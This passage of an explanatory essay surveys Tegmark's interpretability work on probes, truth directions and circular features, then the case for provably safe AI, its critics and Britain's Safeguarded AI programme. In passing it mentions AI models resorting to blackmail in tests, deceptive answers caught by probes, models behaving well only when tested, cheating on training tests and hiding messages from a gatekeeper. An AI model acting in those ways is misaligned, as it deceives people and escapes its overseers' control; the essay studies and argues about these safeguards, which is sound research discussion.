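To find out whether the model uses this information, they looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. One neuron in the smallest Llama-2 tracked release dates, with a correlation of 0.77. When they gave the model a sentence saying that a famous song "was written in 19" and set the neuron to different values, the predicted decade changed, as it did for a film and a book. Another neuron responded to location. When they set it to zero, the model got worse at finishing phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in", where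 the right answer was "Europe".

These neuron experiments are better evidence than the table because they changed what the model did, but they involve just a handful of neurons. For the location neuron, Gurnee and Tegmark listed only the sentences it affected most.

### Whether the map amounts to a world model

In their abstract, Gurnee and Tegmark considered whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or coherent representations of the real world. They favored the second view, writing that the models possess "basic ingredients of a world model". Later in the paper they were more cautious, noting that a map does not describe causes and only conjecturing that models use their maps as part of something larger.

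Gurnee and Tegmark did not run an obvious check on their own data, which was to test whether geography can also be recovered from word vectors. A word vector is a fixed list of numbers that older programs give a word, based only on which other words tend to appear near it. Researchers had been recovering rough geography from such statistics since at least 2009, although Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that those studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities.

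Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the check on their places and historical figures. He represented each name by the average of its word vectors, without running it through a network. These averages predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.87 when he repeated the test with the smallest Llama-2. He could identify some of the clues in the vectors, where eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and western ones are closer to "Purdue" and "UCLA".

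He then tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which gave people with the same name separate vectors. These scored 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, while Llama-2 scored 0.82 for year of death on the same people. The comparison slightly favours the vectors, because each was already matched to the right person and because they were built from Wikipedia, which also supplied much of the data. Llama-2 was still far more precise on places, with a typical error of 758 kilometres, against 2,448 for the vectors.

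The worry about countries was justified. A predictor that always gives the middle of a place's country scores 0.96, better than Llama-2. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's latitude estimates with its average estimate for that country, the score rose from 0.88 to 0.93. When he left out a whole continent, every method did worse than guessing the average.

But he also removed from Llama-2's activations everything a simple probe could use to identify the country, and fitted a new probe to what was left. The new probe still ordered places within their countries reasonably well, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed the information in the word vectors, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2 holds some local geography that simple word vectors do not account for, which supports Gurnee and Tegmark more than Barenholtz's title suggests.

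In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain why such maps appear. If the rate at which two places appear together in text depends only on the distance between them, a probe can read the places' coordinates from word vectors trained on that text. A simple model built on this assumption roughly reproduced how word vectors and language models lay out the 48 contiguous American states.

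Because the world shapes the text, a model that learns the text's statistics also learns a rough map of the world. It is still unclear how much the model uses that map. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) draws on recent philosophical work according to which an internal feature represents something only if it helps to cause the model's behaviour and explains its success. By that standard, the one neuron that can change the decade a model predicts is stronger evidence of representation than a probe's R² of 0.91.

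Nobody seems to have settled the question for the newest models. The largest model Barenholtz tested was the smallest Llama-2, and he recommends repeating the comparison on larger ones. Researchers have since made similar claims about other subjects. In 2026 Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues reported that activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, reveal which emotion a character in a story is feeling, even if the story never names it. Barenholtz used word vectors to choose among twelve emotions for similar stories written by another model. The choices were right 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for random guessing. Sofroniew's group also found that changing the activations in Claude altered how often it used blackmail in tests. Word vectors can't explain that effect, which is a good argument for doing the causal experiment.

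### True and false statements

In the same month as the map, Marks and Tegmark published *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They looked inside the model for a sign of whether a statement is true, which would be more useful for safety than the map. A language model sometimes makes a false statement even though it has the information to recognize the error. Earlier researchers had trained probes to detect this, but critics showed that some of the probes failed on sentences containing the word "not".

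Samuel Marks, then at Northeastern University, and Tegmark suspected that messy data was part of the problem. They wrote sets of short, uncontroversial statements, half of them about very different things from the rest:

- "The city of [city] is in [country]", and the same with "not";
- "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'", and the same with "not";
- comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and the same with "smaller";
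- pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or".

They also made a dataset of texts that were neither true nor false, each ending in either a very likely or a rather unlikely word. A probe that had only learned to detect plausible wording would be good at telling the two kinds apart.

They first had to find where in the model to look. They took the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and the true statement "The city of Toronto is in Canada", and copied activations one at a time from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one. Some copies made the model answer "true" instead of "false". Apart from those over the city's name and the very end of the prompt, the activations that mattered were over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, where the model apparently sums up the sentence.

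In plots of these activations for the two larger Llama-2 models, true and false statements formed separate clusters. Probes also transferred between subjects. One trained only on number comparisons could judge whether Spanish translations were correct with over 95 per cent accuracy. Results were much worse for the smallest model, where statements about numbers clustered by details such as whether they contained "eighty".

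### Subtracting one average from another

"The Geometry of Truth" introduced a simple probe, the **mass-mean probe**. Its direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. It can outperform logistic regression, the usual method.

Suppose the model stores each statement as two numbers. Being true moves a statement to the right, and an unrelated property, perhaps sentence length, moves it diagonally. Two true statements are at (3, 1) and (1, −1), and two false ones are at (−1, 1) and (−3, −1).

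The group averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so the mass-mean direction is their difference, (4, 0), which correctly points straight to the right. Logistic regression instead tends towards (1, −1), the direction with the widest gap between the groups, because the diagonal nuisance cancels out along it.

Both directions classify all four statements correctly, but they give different results when used to change a statement. Adding (4, 0) to the average false statement moves it from (−2, 0) to (2, 0), the middle of the true statements. The other direction's probe classifies the statement as true after a shift of (2, −2), but that shift moves it to (0, −2), where there are no statements.

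Marks and Tegmark ran the real version of this test. They found a direction using statements about cities, then added it to the model's activations while the model was judging Spanish translations. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model became as confident in the wrong verdict as it normally is in the right one. These are the results for the model with 13 billion parameters:

| Training statements | Method | False to true | True to false |
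|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The fourth row is impressive because cities have nothing to do with Spanish vocabulary. The last row is awkward because a direction learned from text with no truth value worked nearly as well in one column, and Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain it. They noticed that truth and plausibility are almost the same thing for Spanish translations, with a correlation of 0.95. These translations are therefore a poor test, since pushing the model towards "plausible" would give much the same result as pushing it towards "true".

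The findings are messier for sentences containing "not", where truth and association in text differ. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, even though Paris and France are closely associated. In the middle layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false city statements was roughly at right angles to the direction for their negations. The two directions were opposite in earlier layers and aligned in later ones. Marks and Tegmark think that the model represents how closely two things are associated in earlier layers and whether a statement is true in later ones. This would explain why training on both statements and their negations helps, because association goes with truth in half the examples and with falsehood in the other half, so its effect cancels out.

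### What became of the truth direction

Lennart Bürger and colleagues studied the problem with negation in 2024. Across several model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, they found that true and false statements separate along two directions, one for truth in general and another along which true and false switch sides when the sentence contains "not". A probe trained only on positive sentences picks up a mixture of the two directions, so it fails on negative sentences. Marks and Tegmark were therefore right that a general truth direction exists, but it does not account for all of the separation between true and false statements.

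Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why models might represent truth linearly. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones, so a model that can tell which kind of text it is reading will predict the next words better. Training on such data was enough to produce this structure in a tiny one-layer model, which quickly memorized individual facts and much later began to separate true statements from false ones. They found a matching pattern in ordinary language models.

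Finding a truth direction is not enough to detect lies. Marks and Tegmark explicitly left deception out of their definition of truth, and admitted they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". In 2025 researchers at Apollo Research trained simple probes directly on honest and deceptive text, using the much newer Llama 3.3. With the threshold set so that the probe raised a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers in their tests, but they judged it not yet good enough to rely on as a defence. The general approach has worked well, but a probe must be trained on examples of lying to detect it.

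### Days of the week on a circle

A language model can represent latitude, or whether a statement is true, along a single line in its activations. By 2024 many interpretability researchers suspected that models represent every concept this way, an idea known as the **linear representation hypothesis**. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own line, and the model's activations at any moment are the sum of vectors along a few of these lines.

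Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, disputed the first part. Tegmark was the senior author. They needed a definition to begin with, because any two unrelated lines form a plane, and nobody would call that a new kind of feature. They call a feature with several dimensions *reducible* if one can rotate and shift it so that it splits into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

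- They are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Their example is latitude and longitude.
- They never occur together. Their example is dog breeds, where a dog that is a poodle is not also a beagle.

Anything else is *irreducible*. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position limits what its height can be. The point farthest to the right, for example, must have a height of zero. Rotating the circle doesn't remove this dependence. Real data never fit the definition exactly, so Engels's group measured how close each candidate came to fitting it.

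To find candidates, the group used sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned list. Covering a circle takes many items, which should be similar to one another, so the group sorted similar items into clusters and examined each cluster separately. In GPT-2, an old and small model from OpenAI, three clusters formed circles, one for the days of the week in order, one for the months and one for the years of the twentieth century. The larger Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. GPT-2's three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 clusters on the group's own measures, and the researchers could make little sense of many of the other clusters. Irreducible features therefore exist, but nobody knows how common they are.

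A model that contains a circle does not necessarily use it. GPT-2, for example, has the circles but got only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" right. Mistral 7B got 31 of the 49 right, and Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 similar questions about months right.

The group tested whether these two models used the circle, on which the seven days sit about 51 degrees apart. For the prompt about Monday, the researchers replaced the model's point on the circle with the one for another day, such as Thursday. They set the rest of the representation to its average over all the prompts, to remove any other information about the day. If the model was using the circle, its answer should move from Wednesday towards Saturday. In the early layers, the swap changed the answer almost as effectively as copying the entire layer from a prompt about Thursday. When the researchers tried points inside and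 outside the circle, only the angle mattered. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" fell between Monday and Tuesday.

This is the most convincing experiment in the three papers because it shows two large models relying on the structure the researchers had described.

Some researchers objected to the paper because a circle lies in a flat plane and so is still "linear" in the mathematical sense. Engels's group agreed, and used "One-Dimensionally" in the title to make this clear. By their account, the discussion led the field to separate the hypothesis into its two parts. The field kept the second, that activations are a sum of a few features, but now allows a feature to have more than one dimension.

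### Where the circles come from, and who built on them

Karkada's group, one of whom works at Google DeepMind, proved that circles have the same origin as maps. Give each pair of words a score, roughly

log(P(i, j) / P(i)P(j)),

which is positive if the words appear together more often than chance, and negative if less often. Training arranges the word vectors so that multiplying two of them, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the results gives their score.

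If each of the four seasons scores 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with the opposite season, the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) fit these scores and lie on a circle. The same happens with the twelve months if the score depends only on how many months apart they are. Each month's vector then contains a cosine and a sine of its position in the year, plus smaller and faster waves. A series that does not repeat, such as historical years, gives an open curve. Gurnee and Tegmark had observed that a linear probe can read off the date, and it can do this by adding up the waves in the right proportions.

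Karkada's group deleted every record of two months appearing together in Wikipedia, but the months still formed a circle in the right order. Seasonal words like "ski" and "beach" carried enough information to place them.

Anthropic's interpretability team took the idea furthest in practice. Gurnee joined the team after his doctorate, according to MATS's *Wes Gurnee*, and in 2025 he led a study of how one of Anthropic's models determines when to start a new line of text. The model represents quantities along a gently rippling curve and uses the curve's shape to determine when a line is full. A company laboratory using the geometric approach to explain its own model's behavior is better evidence that the approach has caught on than a citation would be.

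In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that language models add ordinary numbers with trigonometry, much like the small networks that add hours on a clock. But in 2026 Sheridan Feucht and colleagues reported that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with base-10 addition, so it may not get its answers about months by moving around a circle of twelve. Engels's group had hoped that finding a model's real variables would help researchers turn its internal circuits into programs they could formally verify. They seem to have found the variable for the months of the year, but researchers are still working out how the model calculates the answer.

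## 2023 to 2026: the argument for provably safe AI and its critics

In September 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a way to control AI even if nobody managed to give it good goals. Before taking any potentially dangerous action, an AI system would have to supply a proof that the action was safe, which a simple machine would check. Even a superintelligence that could outwit any human guard couldn't prove something false.

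The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, has a checker only about 300 lines long. People could therefore understand and trust the checker even if an AI had written a proof too long for anyone to read. They would also have to understand the specification, since the proof would show only that the system meets it.

### What they wanted to build

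The basic component is **proof-carrying code**, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Early proofs covered modest properties, such as never treating one type of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to extend the method to whole operating systems and eventually to AGI.

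Safe software wouldn't be enough, because a criminal could simply run a different program. They therefore added three more components:

- Provably compliant hardware is a device that provably obeys a specification, such as a chip that refuses to run code without a valid proof.
- A provable contract is a rule in secure hardware that checks each action before a device carries it out. The model is the "smart contract" on a blockchain, a program that completes a transaction only if agreed conditions hold.
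- A provable meta-contract governs how people may write or change the other contracts, for instance by a certain voting procedure. At the highest level it might encode basic human values.

Somebody who breaks an ordinary contract risks a lawsuit. Under a provable contract, the device would be physically unable to do the forbidden thing.

One application uses an idea that Tegmark and Omohundro credit to Aguirre, an FLI co-founder. AI chips would need a steady supply of short-lived digital tokens to keep running. A regulator could stop issuing its tokens, which would shut down every AI system that depended on them. Biologists do something similar when they breed dangerous bacteria that die without a rare chemical.

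The path to this world has three steps:

1. AI discovers useful algorithms and knowledge, as neural networks do now.
2. AI rewrites these discoveries as code with a proof that the code meets its specification.
3. A global standard ensures that powerful hardware runs only code with such a proof.

People would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI. The first things to protect would be nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous germs, followed by AI chips and the factories that make them. Tegmark and Omohundro accepted that this might be hugely expensive, and asked whether human survival was worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion.

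The global standard is as much a political problem as a technical one, because a chip made in a country that ignored the standard would run any code. In his December talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) called for a law against AGI without quantitative safety bounds. He compared it to the ban on selling medicines whose rate of bad side effects is unknown.

### Why the finished systems would not be neural networks

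Tegmark and Omohundro expected that most of the powerful systems people ultimately deployed would not be neural networks, a prediction they called controversial. Language models looked far too messy inside for anyone to prove much about them. The two argued that replacing the networks would sacrifice little, because their advantage lies in how they learn. Once trained, a network is one of many ways to run a large computation, and ordinary code might do the same job just as fast.

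A language model could write this code directly, but they worried that an AI able to put all its own knowledge into code might have to be AGI already, which could be too late. They proposed instead that a second AI examine a trained network from the outside and extract its algorithm.

Tegmark described a toy example in his talk. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers and used an automated method to turn what it had learned into a Python program. They then used Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those the network never saw in training.

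Addition is an easy case because it has a short algorithm and an obvious specification. There may be no short program for recognizing a dog or holding a conversation, and interpretability researchers are nowhere near extracting one from a large language model. Tegmark hoped to simplify the task by separating a model's facts from its algorithms. He thought most of its parameters store facts, which could go into a database, leaving a much smaller part to verify.

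### The DNA synthesis example

In the manifesto's main example, terrorists use AGI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make its DNA, and spread the virus with drones. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to require a proof at every stage. Design software would produce only molecules that were "provably safe for humans", data centres would run only certified programs, and neither DNA synthesis machines nor drones would operate without a proof of safety.

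This could mean proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, which is a problem in biology. Or it could mean proving that the machine makes only sequences that a biosafety board has approved, which is a problem in engineering. Omohundro later said that they had meant the approved list. Such a machine might work like this:

1. The board reviews a sequence and signs it with a secret digital key.
2. A laboratory sends the sequence and the signature to the machine.
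3. A secure chip checks that the signature belongs to exactly that sequence, and only then switches on the synthesizer.
4. If the chip's sensors detect tampering, it erases its own keys and the machine stops working.

Engineers could plausibly prove that the control program never starts the synthesizer without a matching signature. The proof would not help if the board made a mistake, a thief stole its key, or somebody connected the pumps to a different controller. The signature's security would also depend on mathematical problems that cryptographers believe, but have not proved, to be hard.

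Omohundro's explanation makes the example far more realistic, but it doesn't fit the original text very well. The phrase about molecules that are provably safe for humans suggests a proof about biology, which is how the critics read it.

### Whether proof is the only path

In their manifesto's subtitle, Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI". They start from Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem (not his more famous incompleteness theorem), which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reasoned that because a computer has only finitely many states, a safety property that can't be proved can be violated, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find out how.

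A toy lock illustrates what is right about this argument. The lock has two bits of memory, one for whether a valid key is in and one for whether the bolt is open. It is safe if the bolt is never open without a valid key in. Turning the key opens the bolt, and removing the key closes it.

| Current state | Insert key | Turn | Remove key |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key, bolt closed | Key in, bolt closed | No change | No change |
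| Key in, bolt closed | No change | Key in, bolt open | No key, bolt closed |
| Key in, bolt open | No change | No change | No key, bolt closed |

The lock starts in the first row, and no move leads to a state outside the table. No state in the table has the bolt open without a key, so the table is a complete proof of safety. If the designer had forgotten to make the bolt close when the key comes out, the last entry would be "no key, bolt open", and the table would show how a burglar could get in. For any finite machine whose rules are fully known, checking every state will either prove that it is safe or find a violation.

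But a proof can exist without anyone being able to write it down. A machine with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 states, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, so engineers can't check them one by one. Instead, they look for a shorter proof. For the lock, they could show that "if the bolt is open, the key is in" is true at the start and stays true after each of the three moves. The same proof would work if the lock had another 300 bits to record who had used it. Some safe machines may have no such short proof, though. If engineers fail to find one, the machine may still be safe, and an attacker may find the search for a flaw just as hopeless.

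A proof about a lock also covers only a description of the lock, so it can't rule out an attack the description omits, such as drilling out the bolt. Tegmark and Omohundro gave a real example. An attacker can hide a tiny capacitor in a computer chip so that a rare instruction gradually charges it until it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's ones and zeros would miss this, because the capacitor isn't part of the digital design. They listed provably compliant hardware among the unsolved problems.

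Finally, the specification may leave out something important, as it did for the robot vacuum cleaner in Russell and Tegmark's priorities paper. A lock that never opens would pass the test above but trap people in a fire.

Tegmark and Omohundro replied that people can start with goals that are easy to specify, such as preventing anyone from logging in to a computer without valid credentials. This is sensible, and better computer security would be valuable in its own right. But starting with easy goals postpones the problem Tegmark raised in 2014, that nobody knows how to specify a goal that guarantees human survival.

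They also draw two different conclusions. The abstract states that proof is the only path that *guarantees* safe AGI, which is almost true by definition. Later they argue that it is probably the only way to avoid existential risk. They link the two by pointing out that a clever adversary can fake any evidence short of a proof. That is a good reason not to rely on testing a hostile superintelligence, but it doesn't show that every unproved system will fail or that people can build a proved one in time.

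### Splitting up the search for proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to find the long proofs. If a proof is 40 symbols long and each symbol has two possible values, a blind search would have to check 2^40 candidates, about a trillion. If a statement halfway through divides the proof into two parts of 20 symbols each, searching for the parts separately means checking 2^20 + 2^20 candidates, about 2 million.

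The hard part is guessing the right halfway statement. Programmers do something similar when they divide a large program into small functions and have in mind a reason why each one works. Tegmark and Omohundro thought language models could learn to make such guesses.

This part of their forecast has held up well. In 2023 their best evidence was a system from Meta that had proved 82.6 per cent of the Metamath theorems it was tested on. Levine (2026) reported in *Math for AI Safety* that AI systems take part in mathematical discovery, often producing proofs that a machine can check. AI has also become much better at proving programs correct. But the critics had mostly doubted other parts of the plan.

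### Guaranteed safe AI

In May 2024 a much larger group put forward a broader version. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, used that name for any approach with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

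The world model is needed because most harm happens outside the computer. Without one, a verifier can check an AI's outputs but not their consequences. A rule against harming people would also require formal definitions of "harm" and "cause", which the group admitted were hard to write.

Their standard is more flexible than the manifesto's. A guarantee may be a proof that the AI always meets its specification, or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The weakest kind they accept is an estimate that approaches a true limit with more computing time.

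Dalrymple and colleagues argued that testing cannot provide such guarantees. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. An AI might also recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then. The group compared AI today to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent a decade. The comparison supports theory more than proof, since engineers also rely on testing and generous safety margins.

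The 17 authors included Tegmark, Omohundro, Bengio and Russell. Several others were leading figures in logic and verification, including Joseph Halpern of Cornell, Jeannette Wing of Columbia, Clark Barrett of Stanford and Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley. They did not need Tegmark's fame, so their co-authorship is a good sign that they took the idea seriously.

The manifesto is only limited evidence that Tegmark changed his co-authors' minds, because some of them were already working on the approach. Of the seven lines of research the group named as central examples, four had appeared before the manifesto, in work by Christian Szegedy, Wing, Seshia and Russell. Szegedy, who listed xAI, was the only author to give an AI company as an affiliation.

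### Can anyone model the physical world?

Andrew Dickson wrote the most detailed critique of both papers. He mainly objected that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers had formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the program. He saw no reason to expect stronger guarantees for drones or DNA machines.

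Dickson thought biology was especially hopeless. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect theory, predicting what would happen in a particular body would require detailed measurements of it. He expected AI to help find proofs but not to help with these problems, at least until it was so powerful that the help came too late.

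Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, replied early in 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agreed that every guarantee is about a model, but argued that a model can be vague and still be right. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, a description broad enough to include everything that can happen.

Suppose a water tank must stay below 50 degrees. The engineers know only that the water starts between 18 and 22 degrees and that the heater adds between 1 and 3 degrees a minute. After nine minutes, the water can't be hotter than 22 + 9 × 3 = 49 degrees, so nine minutes of heating is safe. They don't need the exact starting temperature, which answers Dickson's point about measurements. But the method is cautious. They can't approve ten minutes because the water could reach 52 degrees, although it might reach only 28.

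The guarantee fails if the range is wrong. If a fault makes the heater add 4 degrees a minute, the water could reach 58 degrees. Ammann proposes monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simple backup controller when the readings don't fit the model. Engineers then need to prove only that the backup can always take over in time, which may mean looking just a couple of steps ahead.

She applied the same reasoning to viruses. Showing that none of a virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell would be enough to prove that it can't infect people, without predicting a patient's symptoms. This means modelling each viral protein with each protein on the cell's surface, in a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann conceded that it is beyond current capabilities. It also covers only one kind of harm, because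 a gene for a toxin can be dangerous without helping a virus enter a cell.

Dickson also asked how anyone would know that a particular machine was the one described in the proof. Ammann suggested cryptographic identification and tamper-resistant hardware. These should make fraud harder, but somebody still has to inspect the hardware.

Dickson is right to object to the manifesto's promise that harmful actions would be impossible. His objections are weaker against Ammann's version because it promises less. That version could work for a heating system or a power grid, where engineers already know the limits of what can happen. For a pandemic or a political campaign, nobody knows how to set limits wide enough to cover what could happen but narrow enough to be useful.

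### Has the problem only moved?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticized the idea of provably safe AI. He works at Anthropic but stressed that he was speaking only for himself. He also maintains Hypothesis, a tool for testing Python programs that about a million developers use. He likes formal verification and wants it to be part of AI safety research, but he thought its advocates were claiming far too much for it.

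He first pointed out that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far too many for existing verification tools. Simplifying the arithmetic doesn't help, because rounding errors in a real computer can change the result.

In a comment under Ammann's response, Omohundro agreed that nobody was likely to verify large language models directly. He proposed a **gatekeeper** instead, a simple program between the AI and the world. The AI can compute anything, but it must submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the action if the check fails. For the DNA machine, it would check that the sequence is on the approved list, regardless of how the AI came up with it. The manifesto had already included this idea, alongside the more ambitious hope of replacing neural networks.

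A gatekeeper solves the problem of size, but the safety proof then depends on the world model and the specification. Hatfield-Dodds argued that this has only moved the problem "around a bit", because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time studying the threats directly. On the DNA example, he thought proving sequences safe would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

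Ammann replied that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that hers at least makes them explicit so that people can inspect them. This is an advantage over a safety test whose assumptions nobody has stated, but it is much less than a guarantee. Ammann later wrote that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people need to check carefully.

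A gatekeeper also has to watch for hidden messages, because an AI could word a correct answer to manipulate a person or signal to another AI. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse, so it conveys at most one bit of information. This works for some mathematical and engineering problems, but hardly for an essay, which has no single correct version.

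Hatfield-Dodds also doubted that people would be content with AI that only answers questions. He argued that ordinary code won't match machine learning at what it does best. He also argued that somebody will soon ask a question-answering system for the best next action and feed the reply to a robot, and that a simple loop is enough to turn such a tool into an agent. Omohundro answered that an AI can solve any problem people care about by accepting a formal specification and returning a solution with a proof, so it needs no goals of its own. He agreed that someone could easily turn a tool into an agent, and considered this a reason to build gatekeepers into the infrastructure that agents would use.

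Ammann was more cautious about which problems people can specify. She recommended guaranteed safe AI for subjects that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She did not think it was promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. She also did not offer it as a way to control an AI that could discover and exploit new physics.

Hatfield-Dodds took up this point in a comment under her response. He complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood systems to argue that the idea is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is important. He called the idea "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He had attended the workshop where the group drafted the 2024 paper and had turned down an offer to be a co-author. Another commenter thought the charge unfair because less than a year had passed and funded projects were just starting.

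His complaint about the changing subject is the most damaging, because the companies' main products are general-purpose models. A proof about a power grid would make the grid safer, but the same company could release a model that nobody had proved anything about. Ammann's modest version may well be useful, but it isn't a path to controlling AGI unless governments also restrict what AI may do without a proof.

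### A theorem about safe and trusted AI

In September 2025 Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved a result that sounds fatal to the idea. No AI system, they showed, can be safe, trusted and an AGI all at once. Rina Panigrahy works at Google Research and Vatsal Sharan at the University of Southern California. The result depends heavily on their definitions:

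- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may decline to answer.
- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The proof adapts an idea from Gödel and Alan Turing. Suppose an AI system A judges whether programs always finish, and somebody writes a program G that uses A to judge G itself. G runs forever if A judges that G always finishes, and stops at once otherwise.

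If A answers "it always finishes", A is wrong, and therefore not safe. So a safe A must give some other answer, in which case G does finish. Anybody who trusts A can follow this reasoning and be sure that G finishes, but A can never say so. A person has solved a problem that A can't, and A is therefore not an AGI. (This simple version assumes that A always gives an answer and involves no chance. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove the result without these assumptions, and extend it to planning and to finding paths through networks.)

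The proof is sound, but its definition of AGI is very demanding because it requires a system to match people on every problem, including one built around the system's own answer. People also fail at problems built around their own answers. Someone who must answer yes or no to "Will your next word be no?" can't answer truthfully, though a bystander can. A second AI that trusted A could also certify G.

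A gatekeeper doesn't have to match people at everything, so it can refuse to run G and lose very little. Tegmark and Omohundro also wanted engineers to design programs that are easy to verify, and G is hard to verify. A system that never makes a false claim could still do terrible damage, so this kind of safety was not their main concern. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result does not rule out safe, trusted AGI under looser definitions.

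### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is in Britain. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, designed and led the programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says he spent five years on his vision of mathematical guarantees for AI, so he didn't get it from Tegmark. Omohundro thanked Dalrymple for helpful discussions in the 2023 manifesto, so Dalrymple may have influenced it.

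The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

The plan changed in November 2025. ARIA had been about to choose a team to train specialized AI models for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he would probably have rejected every applicant. Ordinary commercial models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire the necessary skills anyway. A colleague suggested cancelling the competition, and he quickly agreed. The £18 million set aside for it went towards better tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

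In 2026 ARIA also cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems, although existing ones could finish. One of these, led by the start-up HASH, included interviews with more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and mathematical models of the industry's supply chains. ARIA explained that the programme had been based on the hope that developers might not release dangerous AI openly, and that this hope had proved wrong. If anyone can get such AI without a gatekeeper, showing that gatekeepers work does much less to reduce the danger.

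Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann judged that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with computer security. Dalrymple's favourite test case was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control. By then ARIA had committed all the money for tools but still had some left for applications. Over the summer ARIA moved to a rolling competition, through which it expected to fund a few projects. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

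The change is partly a success for the idea, because AI became good at formal work sooner than Dalrymple expected. But ARIA has given up, at least for now, on the consensus that would have made gatekeepers the normal way to deploy powerful AI. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs even stronger agreement, with every maker of powerful hardware obeying a global standard.

### What the leading AI companies do

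No leading AI company appears to rely on proofs of this kind in its safety plan. Early in 2025, Ammann summarized the companies' plans for much more dangerous models as hoping to know what to do by the time they built them. Some companies had also promised to pause if they didn't know.

Dalrymple thought the companies might also adopt ARIA's tools to train their models. AI models in training often learn to cheat on tests, but it is much harder to pass a proof checker this way because the code has to be right in every case. Training models to write verified software would make them better at writing proofs, without committing the companies to demand proofs from the models they release.

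Levine reports that companies' current safety practice relies on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. He warns that this is getting harder because newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

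## 2024 to 2025: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks and sparse autoencoders

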